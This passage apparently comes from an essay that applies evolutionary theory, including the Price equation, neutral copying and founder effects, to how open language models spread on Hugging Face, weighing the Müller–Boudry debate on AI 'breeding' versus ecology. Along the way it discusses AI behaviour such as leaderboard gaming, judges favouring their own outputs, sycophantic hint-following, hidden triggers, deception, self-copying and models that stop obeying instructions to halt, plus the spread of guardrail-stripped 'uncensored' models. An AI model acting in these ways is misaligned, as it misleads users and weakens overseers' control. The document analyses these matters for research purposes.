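Take four parents that refuse different percentages of dangerous requests:

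| Parent refuses | Number of derivatives | Each derivative refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 80% |
| 70% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | 40% |
| 30% | 4 | 20% |

The average parent refuses 60 percent of requests and has 2 derivatives. The average of w × z is (90 + 70 + 100 + 120) / 4 = 95, so the covariance is 95 − 2 × 60 = −25, and the selection term is −25 / 2 = −12.5 points. Every derivative refuses 10 points less than its parent, so the transmission term is −10 points. The total change is −22.5 points, which matches the difference between the parents' average of 60 percent and the eight derivatives' average of 37.5 percent.

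Merges fit into this scheme with a small adjustment. When a descendant has several ancestors, Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, divides it among them, so a merge of two models could count as half a derivative for each. A new base model has no parent on the hub and appears in neither term of the equation. Anyone tracking the hub-wide average has to count new base models separately.

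The selection term in the Price equation differs from the response to selection, R, in the breeder's equation. In the earlier breeder's equation example, the parent models that people built on refused 20 points less than average, and derivatives inherited half of that difference, so R was −10 points. In the Price equation, selection would be −20 points and transmission +10. If the derivatives had inherited none of the difference, transmission would be +20 and would cancel selection.

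The Price equation can show how much of a past change came from the choice of parent models, but it can't forecast next year's change, since developers may by then prefer different parents. Some critics dismiss the equation as a tautology because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Frank agrees that it must always hold, but replies that writing a quantity in a new way can reveal hidden relations.

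### Why the licence trend is not evidence of selection

Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face tend to become more permissive along lineages, based on the roughly 15 percent of derivatives whose licence differed from their parent's. They suggest that models are "evolving in response to environmental pressures", such as a preference for openness that outweighs the fear of legal action. But they compared only parents with their derivatives, which measures the transmission term. The same trend could appear whether permissive models had more derivatives than restrictive ones or fewer.

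Suppose half the models on a hub have permissive licences and leave two derivatives each, while the other half have restrictive licences and leave four each. Derivatives of permissive models keep their licence, but 40 percent of the derivatives of restrictive models switch to a permissive one. Only a third of all derivatives have permissive parents, so the selection term is about −17 percentage points. Switching adds about 27 points. The share of permissive licences therefore rises from 50 to 60 percent, even though restrictive models leave twice as many derivatives.

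Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, makes the same point with simulations of 1,000 singers who learn from the previous generation. In the first simulation, learners prefer singers with simple songs. In the second, they pick singers at random but forget details, so they sing simpler versions. In the third, they prefer singers with complicated songs but forget so much that the songs get simpler anyway. Over 20 generations, songs become simpler along almost the same curve in all three populations, although selection favours simplicity only in the first.

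Biologists can often infer selection from a steady trend because DNA copying is faithful and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness, which keeps the transmission term near zero. Fine-tuners change models on purpose, so this term will often be large on a hub. This matters for the dispute about selfish AI because the licence trend concerns what people do to a model after choosing it, while Hendrycks's argument is about which systems multiply.

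Estimating the selection term for licences requires counting the derivatives of every model with a known licence over the same length of time after each model's release. The count must include models without derivatives, because the effect of a licence that puts developers off would show up mainly among them. Laufer and colleagues' dataset records licences, parents and upload dates, so a rough estimate should be possible despite the missing labels.

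Downloads show yet another trend. Longpre and colleagues found that open-use licences were losing download share, mainly to licences with acceptable-use policies, which forbid certain uses. This is compatible with the trend along lineages, because a few heavily downloaded base models with such policies could outweigh thousands of relabelled fine-tunes. But download data don't supply the missing selection term, because they count copies rather than derivatives.

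An experiment could measure selection and transmission separately. Nettle describes one by Eriksson and Coultas, who recorded which of several stories people chose to read and how people changed a story when they retold it. Disgusting content had an advantage at both stages. A study of models could record which parent models developers choose, then assign parent models to developers and measure what the developers' training changes.

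### Random copying

With real data, the selection term includes the effects of chance. In the example with four parents, the models that refused least had the most derivatives. But the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 4 can be distributed among four parents in only twelve ways, so this arrangement would occur one time in twelve even if refusals made no difference. Gardner removes chance from the equation by letting w stand for expected fitness. Observers of a hub see only the actual numbers of derivatives, so they need to estimate what chance alone would produce.

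A neutral model assumes that no variant has any advantage. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, simulated a population of N individuals, each with one variant, such as a first name. At every step, N new individuals replace the old ones. Each new individual either invents a new variant, with probability μ, or copies the variant of a randomly chosen individual from the previous step.

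Most new variants soon disappear, but a few become very common, and nobody can predict which. In the simulations, the proportion of variants with v copies was close to C / v^α, a power law, with α between about 1.5 and 2. If α is 2, there are a hundredth as many variants with 100 copies as with 10. American first names fitted this pattern well, with an α of 1.93 for women's names and 1.73 for men's, and so did decorative motifs on Neolithic pottery from Germany. Patent citations fitted less well, because their α of 3.75 was far above any value in the simulations.

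On a hub, neutral copying would mean that each developer picks a base model by imitating some earlier developer, regardless of the model's qualities. This can produce very unequal numbers of derivatives, so such inequality doesn't prove selection. A power law doesn't rule selection out either, because, as Bentley and colleagues acknowledge, some models with selection, such as those with a fluctuating environment, are often indistinguishable from neutral ones. Kandler and Shennan (2013) later examined how the frequencies of early Neolithic pottery decorations changed over time and found that neutral copying did not describe the changes adequately. Researchers with dated uploads should likewise examine changes over time, since a single snapshot may not distinguish selection from neutral copying.

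Breeding and random copying can also occur in the same population. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that random copying explains how popularity was distributed among dog breeds in the United States over 50 years, apart from large shifts in certain breeds. Breeders control a poodle's traits, but the number of people who own poodles may still depend on imitation. Similarly, developers could control the traits of each model on a hub without anyone controlling which models spread.

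### Cumulative advantage

Cumulative advantage is the tendency of popular things to attract more adopters because they are already popular. Suppose two identical models have one derivative each, and every new developer chooses one to build on, with probability proportional to the number of derivatives it already has. In the long run every split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of the models ends up with at least 90 percent of the derivatives. If a thousand developers tossed fair coins instead, the split would almost always be more even than 55 to 45.

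*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this idea by running the same market several times. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

The researchers ran two experiments with about 7,000 participants each. In each, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their choices served as a measure of each song's quality. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people, who could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so any lasting difference between the worlds had to come from chance and imitation.

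Salganik and colleagues found that success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. It was also harder to predict, since a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads, than in the first, which arranged them randomly in a grid. Some of the increase may have come simply from people clicking on whatever was at the top. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

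*Leading the Herd astray* describes a similar market in which the experimenters showed 12,207 participants false information that inverted the songs' apparent popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

Hugging Face resembles the second music experiment because, as Wu and colleagues point out, users can sort models by downloads or likes. Developers can also run tests and read benchmark results, so quality should matter more than it did for songs. How much more is hard to tell, because nobody can rerun the hub's history to see whether Qwen would come out ahead again.

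### How concentration enlarges chance

When a few parents leave most of the derivatives, their peculiarities have a large effect on the next generation. The effective number of parents measures this concentration:

effective number = 1 / Σp²

where p is each parent's share of all the derivatives. Σp² is the chance that two randomly chosen derivatives have the same parent. Ten parents with equal shares have an effective number of 10. If one of them has 91 percent of the derivatives and the others 1 percent each, the effective number is only about 1.2.

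In Bhandari and colleagues' data, 52 of 4,121 base models had 80 percent of the fine-tunes. If those 52 had equal shares, Σp² would be about 52 × (0.8 / 52)² = 0.0123, and the effective number would be about 81. That is the maximum, because any inequality among the 52 lowers it. If one model had 20 percent of all fine-tunes and the other 51 shared 60 percent equally, the effective number would be about 21.

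Suppose that half of the base models, chosen at random, have a quirk that doesn't affect their success. If all 4,121 had equal numbers of fine-tunes, the share of fine-tunes whose parent has the quirk would almost certainly lie between 48 and 52 percent. With an effective number of 81, the 95 percent range is about 39 to 61 percent, and with 21 it is about 29 to 71. Chance could then easily produce a rise of 10 points in one generation, which would look like overwhelming evidence of selection to someone who treated every fine-tune as a separate piece of evidence.

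Random copying alone can produce strong concentration. In the neutral model, two randomly chosen individuals have the same variant with probability 1 / (1 + 2Nμ), where N is the number of individuals and μ is the rate at which each invents new variants. The effective number of variants is therefore about 1 + 2Nμ, which is only 5 for 250 individuals who together invent two new variants per step.

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) describes how the vision-language label, which marks models that handle images as well as text, spread on Hugging Face through a small number of parent models. About 66 percent of the fine-tunes of vision-language models kept the label, while only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text models gained it. Among the fifteen leading parents listed, one had 28.2 percent of the fine-tunes and the top three had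 48.9 percent. The fifteen shares give an effective number of about 8 parents.

Biologists call it a founder effect when a few founders determine much of what a later population is like. People may well have chosen the founders here because they could handle images, so vision-language models did not necessarily spread by luck. About 60 percent of vision-language models had no recorded parent, so much of the growth came from new base models or from derivatives with missing labels. But whatever made the founders successful, models fine-tuned from them also inherited the founders' other traits.

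### Spread by association

A trait spreads by association if it contributes nothing to success itself but occurs together with something that does. If developers build on a model because it reads invoices well, they also spread its factual mistakes and its manner of speaking. The same happens in animal breeding. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes in 1959, selecting only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

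*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), which mentions the foxes, studies the same effect within the training of a single model. It treats the model's possible answers as a population in which training makes rewarded answers more common, and shows that the Price equation describes the resulting changes. In a simulation, answers earned rewards for quality, and some had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and rarer when it tended to occur in bad ones.

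They also trained copies of a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Models whose hints were right a quarter of the time or less were hardly influenced by them. Adding up the selection terms over all of training predicted the change to within about 3 percentage points.

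Following hints was partly useful in itself in this experiment, because a hint that is usually right helps a model answer correctly. But nobody had set out to reward agreement with mistaken users. Breeders, on a hub or in a laboratory, can therefore get traits they never asked for even when they succeed in selecting for what they want. Such cases support the Darwinian argument less than a trait that spreads because of its own effects, since the unintended trait would lose its advantage if it were separated from the useful one.

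### Four checks, in order

Suppose a researcher finds that models which flatter their users have more derivatives. The first check is to compare this result with a neutral baseline. The researcher randomly shuffles the actual derivative counts among the models, recalculates the selection term, and repeats this several thousand times. If the real value is more extreme than nearly all the shuffled ones, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling preserves how unevenly derivatives are distributed, so a result that depends on one hugely popular parent will not stand out from the shuffled values.

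Next comes a comparison within families. Consider four models from two families, where a higher score means more flattery:

| Family | Flattery score | Number of derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 |
| A | 60 | 6 |
| B | 40 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 2 |

In both families, the less flattering model has more derivatives, yet the selection term across all four models is +10 points, which makes flattery appear to help. Gardner explains how to divide the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. Here the part between families contributes +13.3 points and the part within families −3.3. The part between families is positive because family A is more popular and happens to flatter more.

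Comparisons within families ignore all differences between base models, so they would not detect the effect if flattery really did make base model A successful. The next check is therefore whether the pattern repeats across independent lineages, with each family counted once, however many derivatives it has. If flattery had no effect, the more flattering models would do better in at least nine out of ten families only about 1 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the families are independent, but a popular dataset or a shared teacher model can make them less independent than their family trees indicate.

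The last check controls for maker and release date by repeating the shuffle only among models that the same maker released at about the same time. This shows whether an association remains after accounting for the maker's fame and the model's age. Controlling for early popularity as well is riskier, because it removes not only the effect of a lucky start but also any real advantage that flattery gave a model in its first weeks.

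A trait that passes all four checks could still have spread because of something else that accompanies it in every family, as flattery might accompany fluent writing. To rule that out, researchers would have to change only the trait, publish the altered and unaltered versions under comparable conditions, and count the derivatives of each. They would need many pairs, because in a market with cumulative advantage the counts for two versions could differ widely by luck.

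## Who selects: many breeders or an ecology

Statistical checks can show that a trait gives models more derivatives, but not whether anyone wanted the trait, because breeding and blind selection can leave the same pattern in the data. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out who decides which models get derivatives and compare the results with what those people were trying to get.

### Darwin's three kinds of selection

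In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin described two ways people change animals and plants. In methodical selection, the breeder has a particular result in mind. The pigeon breeder John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for a head and beak. In unconscious selection, people keep their best animals and breed from them. A man who keeps pointers wants good dogs and doesn't intend to alter the breed, but over centuries owners like him do alter it.

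Unconscious selection can change a population in ways that nobody planned. Two sheep farmers, Buckley and Burgess, both started with stock from the breeder Robert Bakewell and kept their flocks pure for more than fifty years. By then the flocks looked like two different varieties. *Unconscious selection drove seed enlargement in vegetable crops* describes a similar effect in plants. Seeds grew larger during domestication even in crops that people grow mainly for their leaves, roots or stems, so early farmers had little reason to select for bigger seeds.

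Natural selection can happen without people. In the *Natural Selection* chapter of the *Origin*, Darwin imagines wolves short of food in a season when deer are their main prey. The fastest and slimmest wolves survive more often, and he saw no more reason to doubt this than to doubt that people can breed faster greyhounds.

Artificial selection is similar to natural selection, but it benefits the people who do the selecting. Natural selection preserves traits that help the animal itself, such as speed in a wolf. Pigeon breeders selected tumblers for very short beaks because they liked the look, and many of the chicks couldn't break out of their eggs, so the breeders had to help them hatch.

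*The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes and two colleagues, 2026) places Darwin's three kinds of selection on a continuum and argues that unconscious selection connects deliberate breeding with natural selection because it has no defined goal. Most selection on a hub is probably unconscious in this sense. A developer who trains ten versions of a Portuguese chatbot and publishes the best one is selecting methodically, but most people who pick a model to build on are more like Darwin's pointer owner. They want a good model this week and have no plans for its lineage. Their choices are still breeding, but we shouldn't expect them to control the result as Sebright did.

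### Control of reproduction

Boudry and Friederich's criterion for domestication is control of reproduction, which they treat as a matter of degree. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, since most choose their own mates. Darwin attributed the small number of distinct cat breeds to cats' habit of wandering at night.

Not everyone accepts this criterion. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, list nine conditions from scholars' definitions and keep only two. They see domestication as heritable change in a population, whether or not people intended it or benefited from it. Rye, for example, probably began as a weed in fields of other crops. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, criticises another recent definition, under which bed bugs are domesticated but racehorses aren't. So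 calling open models "domesticated" means little without stating the criterion.

If the criterion is control of reproduction, it matters who has that control. People control the reproduction of models on a hub one derivative at a time, since a model gains a derivative only when a person, or a program that a person set running, makes one and uploads it. But the company that trained the model loses control when it publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that others can then use and modify the model without the developer's oversight. A farmer who sells a breeding bull also loses control of its reproduction, but the buyer can't copy the bull for free, as people can with a model.

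The result may not be safe, no matter who controls selection. People bred the American Bully XL, and some of these dogs are dangerous even to their owners.

### Husbandry or ecology

The dispute about open models began in earnest in April 2026, when PNAS published Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI*. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes a breeder scenario, where people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

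Their examples of ecosystems include Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody grades the programs, but parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites of those parasites.

Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with farming is too comforting for open models, though they don't put these models in the same class as Tierra. Models are easy to copy and modify, and their success depends on users, hobbyists and competitors as well as on their makers. They write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, then a platform may select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacks. This later selection can bring back selfish traits that the company had bred out.

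Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes these passages and answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Medieval crop varieties and dog breeds came from countless decisions, often unconscious, by thousands of people with no central programme. Criminals who choose a model for its skill at attacks are also getting a trait they value, much as tobacco companies did when they designed addictive cigarettes. Boudry adds that a variety of breeders makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type, since dog breeding has produced many different types.

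Boudry is right that adding more choosers doesn't turn choice into blind selection. His point about variety is weaker, because it holds only for traits the breeders disagree about. If half of a hub's users want models that speak Portuguese, half want Polish, and nearly all of them slightly prefer a model that sounds confident, the population will split by language, but models in both halves will come to sound more confident. The combined effect of these slight preferences can be large, even though no user intended it.

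How far such effects can build up depends on the number of generations. In Longpre and colleagues' download data, only 7 percent of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation, so the companies that train base models remain the most influential breeders on the hub.

People's choices can even push a population in a direction that all of them dislike. Spengler and colleagues mention game reserves where heavy trophy hunting leads to animals with smaller horns. Hunters shoot the animals with the largest horns, so those with smaller horns leave more offspring, although none of the hunters wants that result. So it isn't enough to show that people are doing the choosing.

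The disagreement has practical consequences. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, recommends keeping the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control, which must be "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would end open hubs in their present form. Boudry would ban only the release of AI agents that copy themselves.

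### Selecting for ability

In a second objection to the comparison with animals, Müller and his co-authors argue that AI developers select for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control", while farmers select for traits like coat colour or the size of a corn stalk, which don't affect the farmers' ability to control the population. Boudry replies that people have been selecting chess computers for ability for decades, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control.

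The comparisons with animal breeding and chess programs are both imperfect. People have also bred animals for controllability itself, as with dogs and Belyaev's tame foxes. And chess programs lack the kind of ability that worries Müller and his co-authors. Boudry and Friederich describe a chess program as having no conception of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world. They add that developers are widely expected to build systems with this understanding, because such systems would be much more powerful. Chess programs show that ability in one narrow area need not weaken human control, but they don't show whether the same is true of more general ability.

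Boudry's main argument is that a desire for dominance doesn't automatically come with intelligence. Someone would have to program it, or it would have to arise through thousands of generations of blind selection. But control could also weaken without that desire, if more capable models were less reliable at following instructions. Researchers could test for this by comparing ability and obedience across fine-tunes of a single base model. If every 10 extra points on an ability test went with a 2-point drop in obedience to an instruction to stop, and derivatives inherited both traits in full, then selection that raised the average ability score by 10 points would lower average obedience by 2. Adopters could prevent this decline by also choosing models for obedience, so the objection holds only if the trade-off exists and adopters neglect it.

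Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, and in July 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. They argue that breeders of complex AI systems will inevitably judge them by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, and invoke the precautionary principle to argue that regulators should act before the danger is certain. Boudry objects that this principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology, as with nuclear power.

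Boudry concedes that Müller and colleagues are probably right about outward behaviour and that there is some risk. But he points out that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. Darwin had already observed that people can hardly select for anything they can't see from the outside.

Dogs are a poor guide to rare failures, though, because a dog with a hidden fault has no identical copies. Consider a model that fails disastrously once in every 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. If the model's copies together handle a million requests a day, they will fail about ten times a day. Adopters can't select against a fault they never see, but selection doesn't favour the fault either, unless it comes with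 something they want. The point about outward behaviour is therefore better evidence for a risk of accidents than for the evolution of selfishness.

Hidden faults matter more if they survive correction. *Evolvable AI* mentions deceptive behaviour and hidden triggers, which are cues that set off unwanted behaviour even after ordinary safety training. Boudry thinks that most apparent deception by language models is just their ability to continue a story, and that laboratories respond to it by retraining, which puts deceptive models at a disadvantage. This account of retraining is reasonable for a company replacing its own product, but on a hub the old version and its descendants stay available after the company releases a better one.

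### Models altered to refuse less

"Uncensored" models are a good case for asking whose wishes prevail, because their makers and users say openly what they want. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7 percent. The number of new ones grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads (about 179 million in total) but only 7 likes. Downloads varied widely. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.56 million, so the top ten together had at least 25 million.

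Automated requests inflate these figures somewhat. But *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open model use, found that download counts correlate strongly with all the other available usage data, so the demand for uncensored models is probably real.

A later search gives some idea of how they spread. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used keywords in several languages and the accounts of known makers to collect 17,727 candidates on Hugging Face, which a language model then sorted. It classed 12,360 of them as connected with the removal of safety guardrails:

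| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies for redistribution | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

There are more than two compressed copies for every original. When *The ATOM Report* counts derivatives, it excludes models that people have only repackaged in common formats for home computers. A similar rule would remove about two-thirds of this population. People seem to copy uncensored models mostly to run them, and much less to develop them further.

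These numbers don't yet show that selection favours a lack of refusals. Removing a model's refusals belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Evidence of selection would be altered models attracting more copies or derivatives than otherwise similar models that still refuse.

Even if selection did favour these models, it would be breeding, because the people who download them get what the label describes, or at least believe they do. The result is still against the wishes of the companies that trained the original models to refuse, and of the victims when somebody uses a model for crime.

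The same search found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that build in an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. These are an intermediate case, because the developers chose the model but people who install the finished application may not know which one it runs. The trait can then spread to those users without their choosing it.

The original makers still have some influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of a model's initial training data prevents misuse more robustly. A company that does this can limit what derivatives inherit, even though it can't decide who makes them.

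### Leaderboards and licences

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a set of tests or by people's votes. Developers can improve a model's rank by making the model better or by tuning it to the test or audience. In April 2025, for example, Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote between pairs of anonymous answers, and it came second. The version Meta had released for download was different, and it ranked far lower when the site later added it.

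This kind of tuning benefits the maker, who gets publicity, and perhaps the voters, who get answers they enjoy. It doesn't help adopters who use the ranking to judge how well the published model will do their own work. If real ability and test-specific tuning contribute equally to the differences between scores, then when a model scores 10 points above average, 5 of those points come from tuning, on average. Adopters who pick the top scorers are then selecting for tuning as well as the ability they want.

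So leaderboards could produce an unwanted trait, but it is less clear whether the trait has spread this way. Kahana and colleagues' "hidden gems" had excellent test scores but hardly any downloads, so a high score can't bring adopters unless people see it. A study would need to compare models' scores on a public test with their scores on new questions of the same kind, and check whether the gap predicts how many derivatives each model has.

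Licences involve a different conflict. They tend to become more permissive along lineages, and an uploader who loosens a licence against the original maker's terms gains a wider audience, while the maker loses control over how people use the model.

A permissive licence seems to let adopters do more with a model, but it is invalid if the uploader had no right to grant it. A company that chose the model for its licence wants actual permission, and might drop the model if it knew. By contrast, most adopters of uncensored models know that the refusals have been removed and want them gone. Laufer and colleagues counted licence changes without determining which ones broke the original terms, and Longpre and colleagues' figures for downloads by licence don't identify these cases either, so the number of people who have adopted models with invalid licences is unknown.

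### When a program picks the winners

In all these cases, a person decides to use or build on each model. But developers can also leave the choice to a program. In automated merging, a program combines parent models in many proportions, tests the results, and uses the best ones as the starting point for the next round. In 2024, for example, Akiba and colleagues at the company Sakana AI described a program that combined a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics, and kept the combinations that were best at solving mathematical problems in Japanese.

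The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents, takes an agent from its archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the new version on programming tasks. People decided how to score the agents but did not pick each winner, and Boudry and his opponents disagree about how much the human role in scoring matters. Müller and his co-authors see such methods as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that because people set the tests, which include fixing bugs in existing software, they still determine which agents have offspring.

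Horse racing supports Boudry's argument. Breeding from the winners is artificial selection even though the stable owner doesn't decide which horse wins, because people set the rules of the race and chose to breed by its results. Similarly, a program that merges models according to a human-written score is carrying out a person's choice.

However, selecting models by score doesn't guarantee that people get what they want. Suppose a program tests 1,000 merges on 200 questions, and every merge would get half of all such questions right in the long run. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of the 1,000 will score about 61 percent. The developer would see an 11-point gain even though the winner is no better than the others. The real effect would be smaller because merges of the same parents make many of the same mistakes. Testing the winner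 on fresh questions would reveal the error. A person who never runs that second test still controls which models are bred but doesn't know whether they are improving.

AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, are faster and cheaper than paid human graders but raise a harder problem. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to favour their own summaries over others. This tendency, called self-preference, was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

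In a breeding program, even a judge's mild preference for models like itself can add up. Suppose two families of models, A and B, are equally good and start with equal shares, but a judge from family A gives each A model 1.5 times as many offspring as each B model. A's share rises from 50 percent to 60 percent after one round and to 88 percent after five. Resemblance to the judge is then an evolutionarily selfish trait, since it increases its own copying. The models need not behave selfishly for this to happen, because a judge's preference for a certain way of building sentences would be enough.

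The developer in this example wanted the judge to pick the better answer, but it picked the more familiar one. As long as the judge stays the same, this is still breeding with a faulty measure, and the developer can find the fault by having people grade a sample. If the winner of each round judges the next, it is no longer breeding of that kind, because the standard of judgement changes along with the population and nobody has written it down. Müller and his co-authors list "self-rewarding" agents like these among the developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution. Within the loop, no one is selecting for a trait that anyone wanted, but a person still started the process, can stop it and decides whether to upload the result, so it isn't an ecosystem like Tierra.

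It is hard to tell how often such loops contribute to models on a hub, because the parent labels list the models that went into a merge but don't record what chose the winning proportions.

### Does the trait spread when adopters know about it and dislike it?

In another July letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until it can be measured. They propose assessing AI systems on five properties: whether they create new instances on their own, whether features such as prompts and adapters persist, how new variants arise, what selection pressures act on them, and what access they have to the outside world. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of the agents' lineages, including merges and the reward models used to grade them. Such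 records would help show who or what selected a particular variant.

The five properties show whether something can evolve, but they don't distinguish breeding from ecology very well. Benchmarks, engagement and evasion all appear as examples of selection pressure, although people choose benchmarks deliberately and may be trying to prevent evasion. A more direct test is whether a trait keeps spreading when adopters know about it and dislike it.

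Researchers would take models that have the trait and similar models that lack it. They would publish the facts about the trait prominently on the pages of a random half of the models, leave the other pages unchanged, and count each model's derivatives after a fixed time. For some of the labelled models with the trait, they would also offer an otherwise identical version without it. This step matters because people may say they dislike something and choose it anyway.

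The table gives some possible results. The numbers are derivatives of models with the trait, relative to 1 for models without it:

| Adopters not told | Adopters told | Told and offered a version without the trait | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | The trait spread because adopters hadn't noticed it |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Adopters want the trait |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | Adopters dislike the trait but accept it to get something else |
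| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Adopters don't care, or someone or something else is choosing |

The first result has a parallel in farming. Some weeds have come to look so much like the crop that farmers don't pull them out. Farmers control what grows in the field, and by removing every weed they recognise, they select for the ones they don't. This is the most worrying kind of result for a breeder, but also the easiest to correct, because the weed loses its advantage once farmers have a better way to recognise it. A model that flatters its users might spread in a similar way.

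In the third case, knowing about the fault isn't enough to stop it from spreading. A company might know that a model ignores some instructions and still use it because it is the cheapest that can do the job. This case comes closest to Hendrycks's argument that competition will override people's preferences. The remedy would be to build a version that lacks the fault and costs no more. If nobody can, the trait will continue to spread.

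Uncensored models would almost certainly give the second result, since their makers advertise the trait. Invalid licences and leaderboard tuning would probably give the first, though an adopter who doesn't expect the original maker to sue might ignore a warning about the licence. With an automated merge, telling adopters can't affect the selection that took place before the upload, so researchers would have to tell the person who runs the merging program about its judge's bias and see whether that person changes the judge.

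## Does it matter that models on a hub do not copy themselves?

A model on a hub is a set of files that does nothing until somebody runs it. A person, or a program that a person started, makes every download and every derivative. Animals and bacteria reproduce without such help, so one might think that models can't really evolve, or at least can't evolve in the way Hendrycks fears.

A system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself without a person deciding that it should. Whether the system does the copying and whether anyone decides that the copying should happen are separate questions. It also matters whether self-replication is supposed to be necessary for any selection at all, only for blind selection, or only for the selection of selfish traits.

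### Selection without self-replication

Lewontin's conditions require that some individuals leave more offspring than others, but not that individuals copy themselves. Seedless bananas, for example, spread to new ground only when people plant their offshoots. If growers prefer short, sturdy plants and replant their offshoots, the next plantation will be shorter and sturdier, just as if the plants had seeded themselves.

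A virus can't copy itself unaided either. It has to enter a cell, which copies the virus's genetic material and makes new protein coats. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, calls viruses and genes scaffolded reproducers because they depend on external machinery to reproduce. He calls cells simple reproducers, since they contain the machinery themselves, and animals collective reproducers, since they consist of many cells. He sees no sharp boundaries between these categories, and members of all three can be units of selection.

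An open model is a scaffolded reproducer, and its scaffold consists of the hub's servers, the fine-tuning software and the people who use both. Another resemblance to a virus is that a download passes on only information. *Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?* points out that a virus needs to pass on only information, whereas every cell comes from an earlier cell in an unbroken physical line.

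*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues the opposite, that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to copy themselves without human intervention and keep getting better at it. But it also describes Darwinian evolution as affecting any replicating system that can produce heritable variants that differ in their ability to replicate, and viruses and bananas fit that description. Requiring independence makes more sense as a claim about danger, because people can stop copying a program that depends on them.

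### Heredity imposed from outside

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that surroundings can supply both copying and heredity. He imagines a pond with spaced-out reeds, each surrounded by a floating mat of bacteria. When a mat grows too heavy it sinks, and cells from another mat colonise the empty reed and form a new mat that resembles the one they came from. The bacteria have no adaptation for making mats reproduce, but the spacing of the reeds is enough for mats to be born, die and inherit traits. Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, call this kind of environmental structure an ecological scaffold.

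Rainey also reports a laboratory experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of red and green bacteria, which look yellow together. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. In one version they chose the yellowest wells, and in the other they chose at random. After 35 rounds, the randomly chosen wells had all turned green because green cells grew faster, while the wells chosen for their colour had stayed yellow.

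A well of bacteria can't transfer itself to a new plate, so the experiment shows that selection can act on things that an outsider copies. It also offers some support to Boudry and Friederich, because the experimenters got the yellow they selected for even though the green cells multiplied faster. But they had to keep selecting for it, and the yellow disappeared wherever they chose wells at random.

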